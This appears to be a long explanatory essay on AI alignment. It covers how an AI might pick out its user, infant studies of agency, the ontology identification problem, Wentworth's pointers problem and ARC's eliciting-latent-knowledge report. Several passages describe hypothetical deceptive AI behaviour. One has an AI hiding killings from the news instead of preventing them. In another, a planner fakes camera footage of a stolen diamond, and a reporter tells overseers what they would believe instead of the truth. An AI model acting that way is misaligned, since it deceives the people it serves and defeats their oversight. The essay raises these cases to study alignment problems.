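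### Where each proposal decides what "human" means

The three proposals put the choice of level in different places.

| Proposal | What it treats as the human | Main ways it misses | What happens to the qua problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed human | Whatever produced the outputs of one closed box | The shortest program describes all of physics, or a simulator | It moves into the definition of "simplest" |
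| PreDCA | A program that scores as an agent, could have prevented the AI, is causally close to it and fits a rough model of humans | A part of the person, a group or a simulator fits as well as the person does | It moves into the classifier |
| QACI | Whatever turns the question file into a signed answer | The formula finds the wrong copy of the file, or a forged answer | The formula avoids it for the person but must still decide what counts as the file |

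QACI comes closest to avoiding the problem. A string of bits has a definite length and definite contents, so people are much less likely to disagree about whether a location program has found it than about whether something is a person. The formula also doesn't need to specify whether Mara, her brain or her household gives the answer. If her partner helps her during the hypothetical week, he becomes part of the process the AI relies on, and if she pastes the question into a chatbot, so does the chatbot. The designers can influence this with ordinary precautions, such as choosing a careful person and locking the door.

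That helps more with identifying "the human" than with identifying "what they want", since the AI gets whatever Mara writes down after a strange week in a room. Critics have asked whether a person who suddenly held that much power would still want what they want now. Some would rather point the AI at a process that most people could trust to settle such questions than at any one person's reflections.

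PreDCA is more ambitious, because it is meant to find people who never agreed to take part and to learn their goals without asking them. This requires a definition of a human that can be applied to programs, which so far has only been sketched. None of the three proposals explains how to make an AI pursue a formula, and today's leading models instead learn their aims from examples, ratings and written principles.

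Leake has considered a simpler version of QACI that leaves out the random file and defines the user as whatever is interacting with the computer running the AI. But Mara's fingers, Mara herself and the firm that employs her all interact with that computer, so the designers would again need a way to specify which one they mean.

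## What data do infants and trained models use to recognise agents?

Toddlers soon use the word "person" much as adults do, even though nobody gives them a definition that rules out fingers and families. Either their experience gives them enough evidence to settle what the word refers to, or they start with assumptions that partly settle it. Studying infants who can't yet talk can help show which, since they have seen little and nobody has explained anything to them.

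In most of the experiments, a researcher repeats a scene until the infant gets bored and looks at it for less time, often half as long as at the start, and then shows changed versions. If infants look longer at one of these, researchers usually conclude that it surprised them more.

### Reaching for a toy

In experiments that Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants watched a hand reach for one of two toys. When they had lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The hand then took either the old path to the other toy or a new path to the same toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when it grasped the other toy, which suggests that they had seen the reach as aimed at a toy rather than a place. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker effect. The effect disappeared when nine-month-olds saw an arm-sized rod touch the toy and when six-month-olds saw a mechanical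 claw grasp it.

Infants therefore seemed to treat a hand differently from another object making a similar movement, but the cue they used may have been superficial. In *Is Agency Skin Deep?*, Guajardo and Woodward put a glove on the hand, and neither 7- nor 12-month-olds then treated its grasp as aimed at the toy. A learner that relied on bare skin would fail to recognise Mara's goals whenever she wore oven gloves.

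Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves, fail Woodward's original test. One explanation is that infants learn what reaching is for by doing it. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) proposes instead that three-month-olds don't assume in advance that a reach is for an object rather than a place, but can learn which it is by watching one person reach several times. If that's right, infants start by assuming that a reach has a goal and learn from experience what the goal is.

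Someone who reaches for the bear instead of the ball may want the bear or may be avoiding the ball. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note that earlier research usually assumed infants would think the person wanted the bear. When they tested the two kinds of goal separately, infants were better at representing approach than avoidance. A machine with the same bias would assign a lower initial probability to the reversed account of Mara, which her behaviour alone can't rule out.

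Infants also seem to have a default for how specific a goal is. *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007) reports six experiments on whether 12-month-olds think someone reaching for an object wants that individual object, a narrow kind such as an orange dump truck, or something broader. The infants took the goal to be a kind at least as broad as "truck" or "doll". Applied to Mara, this default would suggest that she wants a glass of something and that any similar glass would do.

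Attempts to repeat the basic result have had mixed success. In Woodward's test, the old path always led to a new toy and the new path to the old toy, so an infant's response could have depended on either the toy or the path. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, showed 30 nine-month-olds all four combinations of old and new toy with old and new path. Looking times didn't differ reliably. Without five infants who had sat through the maximum number of repetitions, the averages for the four combinations ranged from 5.3 to 5.8 seconds. The infants' eye movements depended on the path they were used to, whichever toy was there. Sirois and colleagues had changed the hand's starting position from Woodward's test, so this wasn't an exact repetition. They also gave seven teams the same measurements of the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort. Two teams found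 nothing, and the other five disagreed about what they had found.

A stricter test is whether infants look toward the goal before the hand arrives. Cannon and Woodward (2012) reported that 11-month-olds do. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to reproduce this in two laboratories, with 144 twelve-month-olds in one study and 104 participants, from 11-month-olds to adults, in another. In every experiment, infants looked to where the hand or an animated fish had gone before, even though the toys had changed places.

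However, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) found the original looking-time effect twice in 11-month-olds watching simple animated shapes, with p-values of 0.040 (24 infants) and 0.049 (48 infants), both just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Infants probably do notice when someone's apparent goal changes, but the effect is fragile, and there is little sign that they use the goal to predict the next reach.

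### Taking the short way

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a box with a door. They asked 34 of the students simply to describe the film, and only one did so mostly in geometric terms. The rest described the actions of living things, usually people. Movement alone was enough for them to see agents, but they had about twenty years of practice at watching people.

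*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested a similar ability in infants. Infants watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a barrier and touch a large circle. The researchers then removed the barrier. On some trials the small circle went straight across, and on others it jumped as before. Infants looked longer at the jump, though they had already seen it many times. A control group, which had first watched the same jump with no barrier in the way, looked equally long at both paths.

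Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum (2009) turned this sort of reasoning into a calculation called inverse planning:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{scene}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{scene})\,P(\text{goal} \mid \text{scene}).$$

The first factor on the right comes from a model of someone planning a route, in which shorter routes are more likely. Baker and colleagues showed people a figure moving through a maze with three possible destinations and asked how likely each was to be the figure's goal. The calculated probabilities closely matched the participants' answers.

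It also accounts for both groups of infants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the straight path takes 4 steps, the jump 6 and a wide detour 8. Each step subtracts one point, and β is 1 in the exp(βQ) rule.

| Path to the large circle | With the barrier | Without the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, 4 steps | Blocked | 86.7% |
| Jump, 6 steps | 88.1% | 11.7% |
| Detour, 8 steps | 11.9% | 1.6% |

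Once the barrier is removed, an observer who has worked out the goal would find the familiar jump unlikely, while one who had only learned the movement would expect it again. In the control group, each jump had an 11.7% chance if the small circle's goal was to get to the large circle. Six in a row would have a chance of about 1 in 380,000, so an observer would soon doubt that the small circle was taking an efficient route to anything and would have no reason to expect a straight path later.

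*The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) reports the same result for nine-month-olds, even when the researchers removed other signs of life, such as the circle starting to move by itself. On this evidence, infants make a quite abstract assumption that an action has a goal if it is the most sensible way of reaching that goal, given the obstacles. An observer can apply this assumption to things without skin or a face, but must already have separated the scene into a mover, an obstacle and a destination.

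Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted the result but rejected the emphasis on rationality. They argued that infants expect anything with a goal to be able to adjust its movements, as an animal does when its target moves. If only rational things could have goals, they said, there could be no irrational agents. They also asked whether infants would still see a goal if the circle jumped higher than necessary or did a few flips. Mara sometimes walks past the glass, checks her phone and then comes back for the glass, so a learner with too strict an idea of efficiency would fail to recognise her as an agent.

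The preference for efficient routes has held up better than the reaching result. Stojnić and colleagues found it in both of their experiments, with a p-value of 0.008 in the larger one. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when a character took a needless detour to an object. The Bayes factor was 324, meaning the data were 324 times as probable with the effect as without it.

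### Goals without beliefs

Csibra and Gergely argue that one-year-olds can do all this without attributing a mind to the circle, because they need to represent only the barrier, the large circle and the future state in which the two circles touch. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) takes a similar view of how infants attach goals to actions.

An observer with only this kind of understanding can't explain why Mara reaches for a glass of vinegar when she is thirsty. The observer would also have to represent the kitchen as she believes it to be. Csibra and Gergely think children add this understanding of beliefs later. They also note that it lets an observer change what Mara does by telling her something, rather than only by moving things around.

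In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds look to where a person with a false belief is about to go. Later studies have struggled to repeat this result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues could not replicate it with 48 children, or in a second attempt with 78 (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018). Kampis, Kármán and colleagues could not replicate it with 160, even though two of the original researchers took part (*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, 2021). Only about half of the children looked to the right place when no false belief was involved, so the method may not be able to show what two-year-olds understand. Still, the evidence that children grasp goals early is now much stronger than the evidence that they grasp beliefs early.

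### Something that answers back

Infants might also recognise agents by how those agents respond to them. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested 83 twelve-month-olds, most of them with a dog-sized object covered in brown fake fur. For some infants, the object beeped when they made a sound and flashed a light when they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed the same amount, but in time with a recording of another infant's session rather than with their own behaviour. Some versions had eyes, a nose and ears, and others had no face. After a minute, the object turned 45 degrees to one side.

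Johnson and colleagues counted each infant's looks in the direction of the turn and subtracted the looks in the other direction. Chance would produce a score of zero.

| What turned | Responded to the infant? | Had a face? | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult stranger | Yes | Yes | 1.62 |
| The furry object | Yes | Yes | 1.54 |
| The furry object | Yes | No | 1.35 |
| The furry object | No | Yes | 1.18 |
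| The furry object | No | No | −0.46 |

The last score isn't reliably different from zero. Either a face or a well-timed response was enough to make infants follow the object's turn, and having both made little difference. Infants followed the stranger no more than they followed the object. Adults who saw the same object described it as looking around or wanting something in the three conditions where infants followed its turn. In the fourth, they mostly described it as a brown thing that made noises.

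The pattern suggests that infants start with a category wider than "person", which would also include pets and some machines. Johnson and colleagues say their results leave open whether infants who follow an object's turn think it has a mind. A 2024 review, *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, reports that twelve-month-olds follow a robot's gaze but don't expect to find an object where it is looking, although they do expect this when a person looks somewhere.

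The kitchen AI could use timing as a cue without knowing anything about faces, much as PreDCA measures how quickly information passes between the AI and its user. But this cue would also identify the smart speaker on Mara's counter as an agent, perhaps more reliably than Mara. The cue also works only if the observer acts. Beier and Carey (2013) found that infants use a separate, more context-sensitive mechanism when they watch something respond to another person instead of to them. An AI that silently watches Mara talk to her partner would have only that kind of response to others as evidence.

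### What a new word names

A toddler who hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past learns a word for rabbits from one or two examples, far too few to rule out that the word means the rabbit's ears, its fur or a brief stage of its life. In the 1980s, the psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that children assume a new word refers to a whole object. She also proposed that they assume each thing has only one name, so a child who already has a word for the object tends to try a part or property instead. Someone can therefore teach a child both words by calling Mara "Mara" and then pointing to her and saying "elbow".

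Children don't apply the assumption to everything. In experiments by Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke (1991), two-year-olds who heard a new word for a solid object extended it to objects of the same shape in other materials. When the word was for a soft substance, such as a blob of gel, they extended it to the same substance in other shapes. This suggests they would learn "glass" as a word for an object and "water" as a word for a substance.

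For a machine, these assumptions would rule out Mara's arm, her cells and the pair "Mara plus glass" as meanings of "Mara". But the machine would first need a way to tell what counts as a whole object. Infants do this using other expectations, such as that an object moves as one connected piece and can't jump from place to place. They also seem to expect lifeless things to affect each other only by touching, while people can respond to each other across a room. This last expectation would help to separate Mara and her partner from the furniture, but an atom-level model would need a way to apply it to particles that all push on each other constantly.

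Some of this structure may not have to be built in. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network with no whole-object rule on 61 hours of video and speech, recorded by a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match words with images, and later picked the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the child had turned toward interesting things, and the parents tended to name what the child was looking at, so the data already reflected their assumptions about what is worth naming. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) offers tasks from infant research for language models trained on text like the speech young children hear. Researchers can change what these models learn from, which they can't do with children, and see which abilities the models still develop.

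### Machines take the infants' tests

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), which Stojnić and colleagues used, shows machines and infants the same short animations. Each task has eight clips of a shape behaving consistently, then an expected ending and a surprising one. To succeed, a machine must predict the surprising ending less accurately than the expected one. The tasks cover whether a shape pursues objects or places, whether two shapes can have different goals, and what happens when a goal is out of reach. They also cover whether shapes move efficiently, what to expect from a shape that has moved inefficiently, and whether a shape fetches a key only when a barrier requires it.

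Infants passed the object and efficiency tasks. They didn't show the expected surprise in the task with two shapes or the one with an unreachable goal, so they may not keep track of whose goal it is. A machine that copied them exactly could learn that someone in the kitchen wants water and then expect Mara's partner to want it too.

The neural networks in the study failed to capture what the infants knew. A later network based on a video transformer, which relates different parts of a clip to each other, came closer, but its errors suggested that it partly relied on quirks of its training clips. By contrast, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) used a model with goals, preferences and efficient planning built in, which did very well on most of the tasks.

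*AGENT* (2021) tests similar abilities in 3D scenes, adding hidden obstacles and trade-offs between a goal's value and the effort of reaching it. Again, a model with built-in planning and physics usually beat one that learned from examples, especially when the test differed from the training. But the model with built-in planning and physics needed an accurate reconstruction of the scene, in which the moving figure was already a separate object. The benchmark results therefore support building in a prior about how agents behave, but provide almost no evidence about how to find the agent in the first place.

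More recent tests use recordings of real people. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark with 3,477 recordings from 348 people who wore recording devices, in which the model has to infer the wearer's goal. When choosing the goal from a list, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to suggest a goal, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. Those scores are from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

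A model can also be better at reasoning about agents than at simpler perception. In *BabyVision* (2026), people did far better than the models of January 2026 on 388 visual questions, most of which need little language or knowledge. A model could therefore answer many questions about thirst correctly and still lose track of which glass Mara had put down.

### Data that people have already divided up

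Models trained on human writing don't face the kitchen problem in its original form, because the writing already distinguishes people from the things around them. For example, "Mara reached for the glass because she was thirsty" has a person as its subject, separates her from the glass and implies that she wants a drink. Video filmed by people contains less of this information, but someone usually pointed the camera at a person and kept that person in the frame. These models need to learn how people divide up the world, which is much easier than discovering from atoms that it can be divided that way.

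*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a language model keeps track of what characters in a story believe. The model was given short stories in which, for example, one character fills a bottle with beer and another fills a cup with coffee. The characters can see each other's actions in some stories but not in others. The model attaches internal tags to each character, container and drink, and uses them to find the matching drink when asked what a character believes. When the researchers copied these internal signals from one story into another, the model's answer changed as they had predicted. This is much better evidence than a correct answer alone, because it shows that the model uses the stored link between a person and a belief. However, the stories name the characters, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model could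 pick them out without names.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, a machine's concept of a person might match ours even without a shared training set. Sotala discussed a similar idea before modern language models existed and suggested using brain recordings to check it. He describes an experiment in which researchers recorded people's brain activity while they saw drawings of tools and dwellings or words for them. The researchers trained a program on all but one participant's responses to the words, then tested whether it could tell tools from dwellings using the remaining participant's responses to the drawings. It could for 8 of the 12 participants. Sotala proposed translating between a person's brain and an AI in a similar way.

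Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn captions of photographs into lists of numbers, which predicted much of the activity in the higher visual areas of people looking at the same photographs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that image models and text models represent data in increasingly similar ways as they improve. One of its tests uses about a thousand pictures with captions. For each pair, it finds the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a text model, then counts how many pairs appear in both lists. In the best cases the overlap was about 16%, against roughly 1% by chance. The paper leaves open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

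Critics have found problems with the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*) show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the evidence for a shared overall structure disappeared, though the same items still tended to be close neighbours in different models. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that, with one common way of dividing the data, a trivial predictor that used only which recordings were close together in time predicted brain activity better than language models did.

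Sotala anticipated another objection, that systems trained on human language will classify the world as humans do. Convergence is therefore encouraging for a model that learns from text, but it is weak evidence that a model learning from atoms would form the same concepts. Testing that would require training a system on physical measurements that people hadn't selected or labelled, then looking for a concept of a person inside it.

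### Recognising a want and serving it

As in Wentworth's keyboard example, a model can understand what Mara wants without having any goal that refers to it. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), language models and people had to plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief, sometimes true and sometimes false. False beliefs were harder for both to create, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success with them were about a sixth of its odds with true beliefs. But creating either kind of belief uses the same understanding of what another person can see and infer, and only the instructions determine whether that person ends up better informed.

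Infants show a related gap. The study in which 12-month-olds noticed a needless detour was mainly about helping, and it found that they recognised what the character was trying to reach but found no evidence that they understood help as making someone else better off. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a replication across many laboratories, also cast doubt on a well-known 2007 finding that infants prefer a character who helps to one who hinders. Only about half of the infants in the replication chose the helper.

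### What each kind of data can settle about Mara

Suppose the AI could get any kind of data about the kitchen and could already interpret it. The second assumption is generous for an atom-level model, in which speech is just a pattern of air pressure. Different kinds of data rule out different candidates, so combining them can help. The AI can't tell whether Mara likes water by watching her reach for it, but it can learn which words to listen for when she talks about what she drank.

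| Data | What it can tell apart | What it leaves tied |
|---|---|---|
| Passive motion data | Mara from the tap water, because she goes around chairs to reach things; Mara from the glass, once she has put it down | Mara and her household, when they act together; liking water and always failing to avoid it |
| Interventions | Mara from her arm, because she uses the left one if someone holds the right; wanting water from wanting this glass | Mara and her immune system, since both adapt; liking water and always failing to avoid it |
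| Speech | Mara from her cells and her arm, which can't answer questions; a drink for herself from water for the basil | Mara and her employer, if she is reading out its message; sincere thanks and polite thanks |
| Labelled examples | Persons from cells and households, if the examples include all three | Mara, her body and her present stage, because every picture of one is a picture of the others |
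| Brain recordings | Reaching from thirst and reaching from habit; possibly liking and disliking, if the AI can tell which signals are which | Mara and her brain; any wants whose signals nobody has learned to read |
| Causal history | Mara, who switched the AI on, from her twin and from any copy the AI makes later | Mara, her fingers, her cells and her employer, which all played a part in switching it on |

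## How do a person's wants connect to the AI's model of the world?

Suppose the AI has found Mara and concluded from her words and habits that she wants water. To act on this, it needs a rule for determining from an arrangement of atoms whether she has what she wants. Mara can't supply one. People wanted water long before anyone knew its chemistry, and most people who ask for a glass today aren't thinking about molecules.

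A chemist could offer a short rule, such as counting the H₂O molecules in the glass. A thought experiment about a simpler substance shows how such rules can fail.

### The diamond maximiser

The standard test case for ontology identification is a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond looks easy to define, because each of its carbon atoms bonds with four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The machine's model stores each atom as the number of its element, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is element 6, so the programmers tell the machine to count every 6 whose list contains exactly four 6s.

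The machine then discovers nuclear physics and builds a better model out of protons, neutrons and electrons. The world contains as much diamond as before, but nothing in the new model has the label 6, so the diamond count is zero whatever the machine does.

The machine might keep acting. Suppose it still gives the old physics one chance in a million. Plan A would fill the Solar System with diamond if the new physics is right, and plan B would make a single diamond if the old physics is right. Each plan does nothing otherwise. The goal gives plan A a score of zero and plan B a score slightly above zero, so the machine chooses plan B, as if it were certain of a theory it considers almost certainly false.

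Restricting the machine to models made of atoms doesn't help. The simplest such model that fits the results of nuclear experiments might be a gigantic computer, built from old-fashioned atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends its output to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside that computer.

A person would easily get past the discovery by deciding that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons. But that decision also counts carbon-14 as carbon, since it has six protons and differs from ordinary carbon only in having two more neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds but is radioactive, so someone who wants a hard drill bit might accept a diamond made of it, while someone who wants a ring might not. The chemist's rule for Mara has a similar problem with heavy water, in which each hydrogen atom has an extra neutron.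 She has probably never considered whether heavy water counts as what she wants. One glass would do her no harm, but it would be dangerous if it replaced a large part of the water in her body.

The machine could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to identify them. If its definition of a programmer also mentions carbon atoms, it can no longer identify either programmers or diamonds. The same problem can arise well before the machine learns any new physics. For example, it may find a faster way to store a crystal, as one repeating unit and a size. Its model then has no separate entry for each atom, so a goal that counts those entries will miss the diamond.

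### Carrying a goal from one model to the next

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a systematic way to adapt an agent's utility function when its model of the world is replaced. Each model has a finite number of states. At each step, the agent's action determines the probability of moving to each state, and the new state produces an observation. The original utility function, U₀, scores the states of the old model.

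The method looks for a map φ that translates each state s of the new model into probabilities for the old states t. The new state then gets the average score of its translations:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\,U_0(t).$$

To choose φ, the method pairs it with a map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹. A good pair lets either model stand in for the other. Someone could translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, if T^x holds a model's predictions for action x and A its predictions for observations, then

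$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \quad\text{and}\quad A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi,$$

and the same should hold with the models swapped. The method picks the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers there are five squares. The table shows the best map de Blanc's program found, with rounded numbers. The last column applies the same map to an agent that wanted to stand on the third of the four squares.

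| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still goes there, as most people would expect. The ends are easy to match because the agent can see when it has reached one. The middle matches less well. In the new model, moving right from square 3 always leads to square 4, but the detour through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 36% and square 5 about 50%.

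De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A kitchen with 10^28 atoms would be too large for it. The program found several different maps that no small change could improve, and kept the best from ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same.

The method also has a deeper limit, because it matches states only by their role in predictions. If two states can be swapped without changing any prediction, the method can't tell which is which. Suppose Mara hopes that an old friend she has permanently lost touch with is happy. If nothing she or the AI will ever observe depends on whether the friend is happy, a map that translates "happy" as "unhappy" fits as well as the correct one.

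Designers might try to avoid the search by fixing at the start a rough model that contains diamonds but leaves open how they behave in detail. Every more detailed theory the AI considers would then have to specify which of its states contain diamond. The goal would always be well defined, but two theories with the same physics and different definitions of diamond would make the same predictions, so the choice between them would depend on the AI's prior.

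### When the harm is out of sight

In Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, an AI tries to learn what someone values by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. In some of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures usually don't show it, so the person ranks those worlds about as high as the peaceful ones. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 worlds with a genocide, a picture of a news broadcast shows a mass grave, and the person ranks those 20 low. The rule that best fits the rankings is to keep mass graves out of the news, and an AI that follows it has a reason to hide killings but little reason to prevent them.

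The person wanted there to be no genocide, whether or not they ever found out. Wentworth states the general point using latent variables, which people infer and never observe. An idealised person chooses the action a that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\,u(X) \mid a\,],$$

where M is the person's own model of the world, u is what they value, and X includes other people, trees, cars and much else that they infer from what reaches their eyes and ears. People want u itself to be high, though all they can ever calculate is their estimate of it. But X belongs to the person's model. The AI's model may have no such variables, and then it is unclear what it would mean for u to be high in the real world.

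If the AI plans with Mara's model, it will make her mistakes, but if it plans with its own, her wants may not refer to anything in it. Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to the variables in Mara's, and what "correspond" should mean. Natural latents, the summaries that two modellers must share under certain conditions, were a later attempt to answer part of this question. Wentworth is optimistic about concepts like "tree", because even an alien could notice that it can learn something about other trees by examining one.

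Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem. They would have to foresee the effects of each action, which takes more thought than they can manage and a more accurate understanding of the world than they have. Some actions wouldn't fit into their understanding at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's.

Watching Mara more closely won't solve this problem either, because she may care about people whose lives she will never affect, and her choices contain no information about how much she cares. The planner-and-reward ambiguity arises because people make mistakes, but this ambiguity would remain even if Mara never made any.

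### Charlie wants to go to the gym

Charlie Steiner (2019) points out in *The AI is the model* that "abstraction is contagious", meaning that translating one concept tends to require translating many others. If Steiner wants to go to the gym, an AI that models the world as atoms should be able to recognise that wish, even though no particular arrangement of atoms is the thing he wants. He can be said to want something only when he is described as an agent, and that description also needs a gym and some notion of going there.

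Steiner compares this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *umwelt*, the world as a particular animal experiences it. A tick's umwelt consists mostly of mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature, and things to climb. Mara's includes her basil, her favourite glass and a promise to her partner, and the AI has to model all of these to understand what she is doing in the kitchen.

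The AI couldn't convert the result into a table of scores for physical outcomes and then discard the umwelt, because the table would be too large. It would have to cover whole histories, since people care about how long things last and how they change. Even a toy world with 100 yes-or-no facts and ten moments in time has 2^1000 possible histories, far more than any machine could list. The AI has to keep the short version, "Mara wants a drink", which is useful only alongside the model that gives meaning to "Mara" and "drink". A planner would have to consult that model constantly, and if engineers train the system as a whole, its parts will grow to depend on one another. People also have opinions about how an AI should weigh evidence about their values, so learning those values could change the rest of the AI. Steiner concludes that human values probably won't be a separate object that someone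 could move from one AI to another.

This argument is persuasive about removing values from an AI, but a want can depend on a model and still have an identifiable place in it. Similarly, an address is meaningless without a map, yet anyone with the map can change the address on a parcel. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (Jozdien, 2024) discusses a similar proposal to find the AI's internal concept of what its designers want, find the process it uses to search for plans, and connect the two.

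Jozdien has doubts about both parts. A search process that is efficient at one goal may rely on shortcuts that don't work for another, so connecting it to a new goal could mean relearning them. The concept may also be vague, because a model learns each concept only as precisely as its training required. If the model later becomes more capable, a vague concept could become more precise in several different ways. Jozdien suggests making the target part of training throughout, so that the concept improves as the model does, and accepts that the designers would then need a good specification of the target.

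### Do animals have souls?

Some wants refer to things that don't exist. Jozdien imagines meeting an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person could explain modern theories of moral status, but the altruist would probably walk away within a minute. They could also answer the altruist's underlying question, which is roughly whether it matters how we treat animals, and simply say yes. The literal answer might be that nothing has a soul, but that would mislead someone who would take it to mean that animals don't matter.

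Wentworth's example of caring about the happiness of ghosts is harder than "soul", which at least has some modern concepts close to it. Suppose Mara leaves a glass of water on a grave so that her grandmother's ghost won't be thirsty. The AI's model contains no ghost. If the AI aims for Mara's peace of mind instead, it could fake a message from the ghost, which she would hate if she found out. If it drops the want, it might clear the glass away. It could also consider what she would want if she stopped believing in ghosts. She might go on leaving the water in memory of her grandmother, or she might be embarrassed and stop.

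Physics can't determine how to match a person's concepts to the AI's model of the world. People have some practice at revising what they care about when they turn out to be wrong about part of the world, and they have views about how to do it well. Those views may differ from person to person, which counts against applying one general matching rule to everyone.

A commenter on Jozdien's post suggested that the AI could hedge over possible interpretations by choosing the plan that does best under its least favourable interpretation. Suppose "has a soul" might mean either "can suffer" or "can reason". One plan scores 0.5 under both meanings, and another scores 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The rule ranks them equally because their worst scores are the same, even though the second plan is better under one meaning and no worse under the other. Another commenter proposed adding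 the logarithms of the scores, which gives −1.39 for the first plan and −0.80 for the second, so the AI picks the second. The same commenter doubted that an AI could keep track of all the possible meanings. A third person replied that planners already cope with enormous numbers of possible plans.

Someone else argued that an AI with a language model inside it already handles this well, because language models learn concepts in order to interpret what people mean. Such a model can represent what people believe about vampires and unicorns without treating either as real. That seems right for understanding the altruist's question, but a full account of what people have believed about ghosts doesn't settle what the AI should do with the glass. Other commenters thought that "suffering" and "moral status" might turn out to be as confused as "soul". If so, an AI that translated the altruist's question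 into our concepts would have the same problem with today's concepts as it had with those of three centuries ago.

### A reporter that tells people what they would believe

If the AI's model contains what Mara cares about in some form, perhaps she could just ask the AI about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined how designers might train an AI to answer such questions honestly. Announcing the report, ARC said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

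Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and its planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. The planner might find a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must represent the picture and the theft in some way. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

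Designers can train the reporter only on cases where people can check the answers, and at least two kinds of reporter would answer all of those cases correctly. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. In Mara's kitchen, the question might be what is in the glass.

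| What is in the glass | What Mara would conclude from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water from the tap | Water | Water | Water | Yes |
| Vinegar from a labelled bottle | Vinegar | Vinegar | Vinegar | Yes |
| Vinegar, poured off camera | Water | Vinegar | Water | No |
| Nothing, but a screen in front of the camera shows a full glass | Water | Nothing | Water | No |

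The two reporters get identical scores in training, and they come apart in exactly the cases where Mara most needs to be told something.

Preferring simpler reporters might favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a model of how Mara reasons, while the translator needs only the meanings of the words in the question. But the translator gets longer as the AI's model of the world gets further from the human's. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works in low-level physics and a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. Each layer they add between the physics and the people, from solid objects down through molecules and atoms to fields, makes the translator longer but leaves the human simulator the same length. The translator would probably still be shorter for a question about water, since a water molecule is easy to describe, but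 it might not be for "Is Mara pleased?" They don't consider the physics example realistic, and worry more about models that use messy concepts with no short explanation in human terms.

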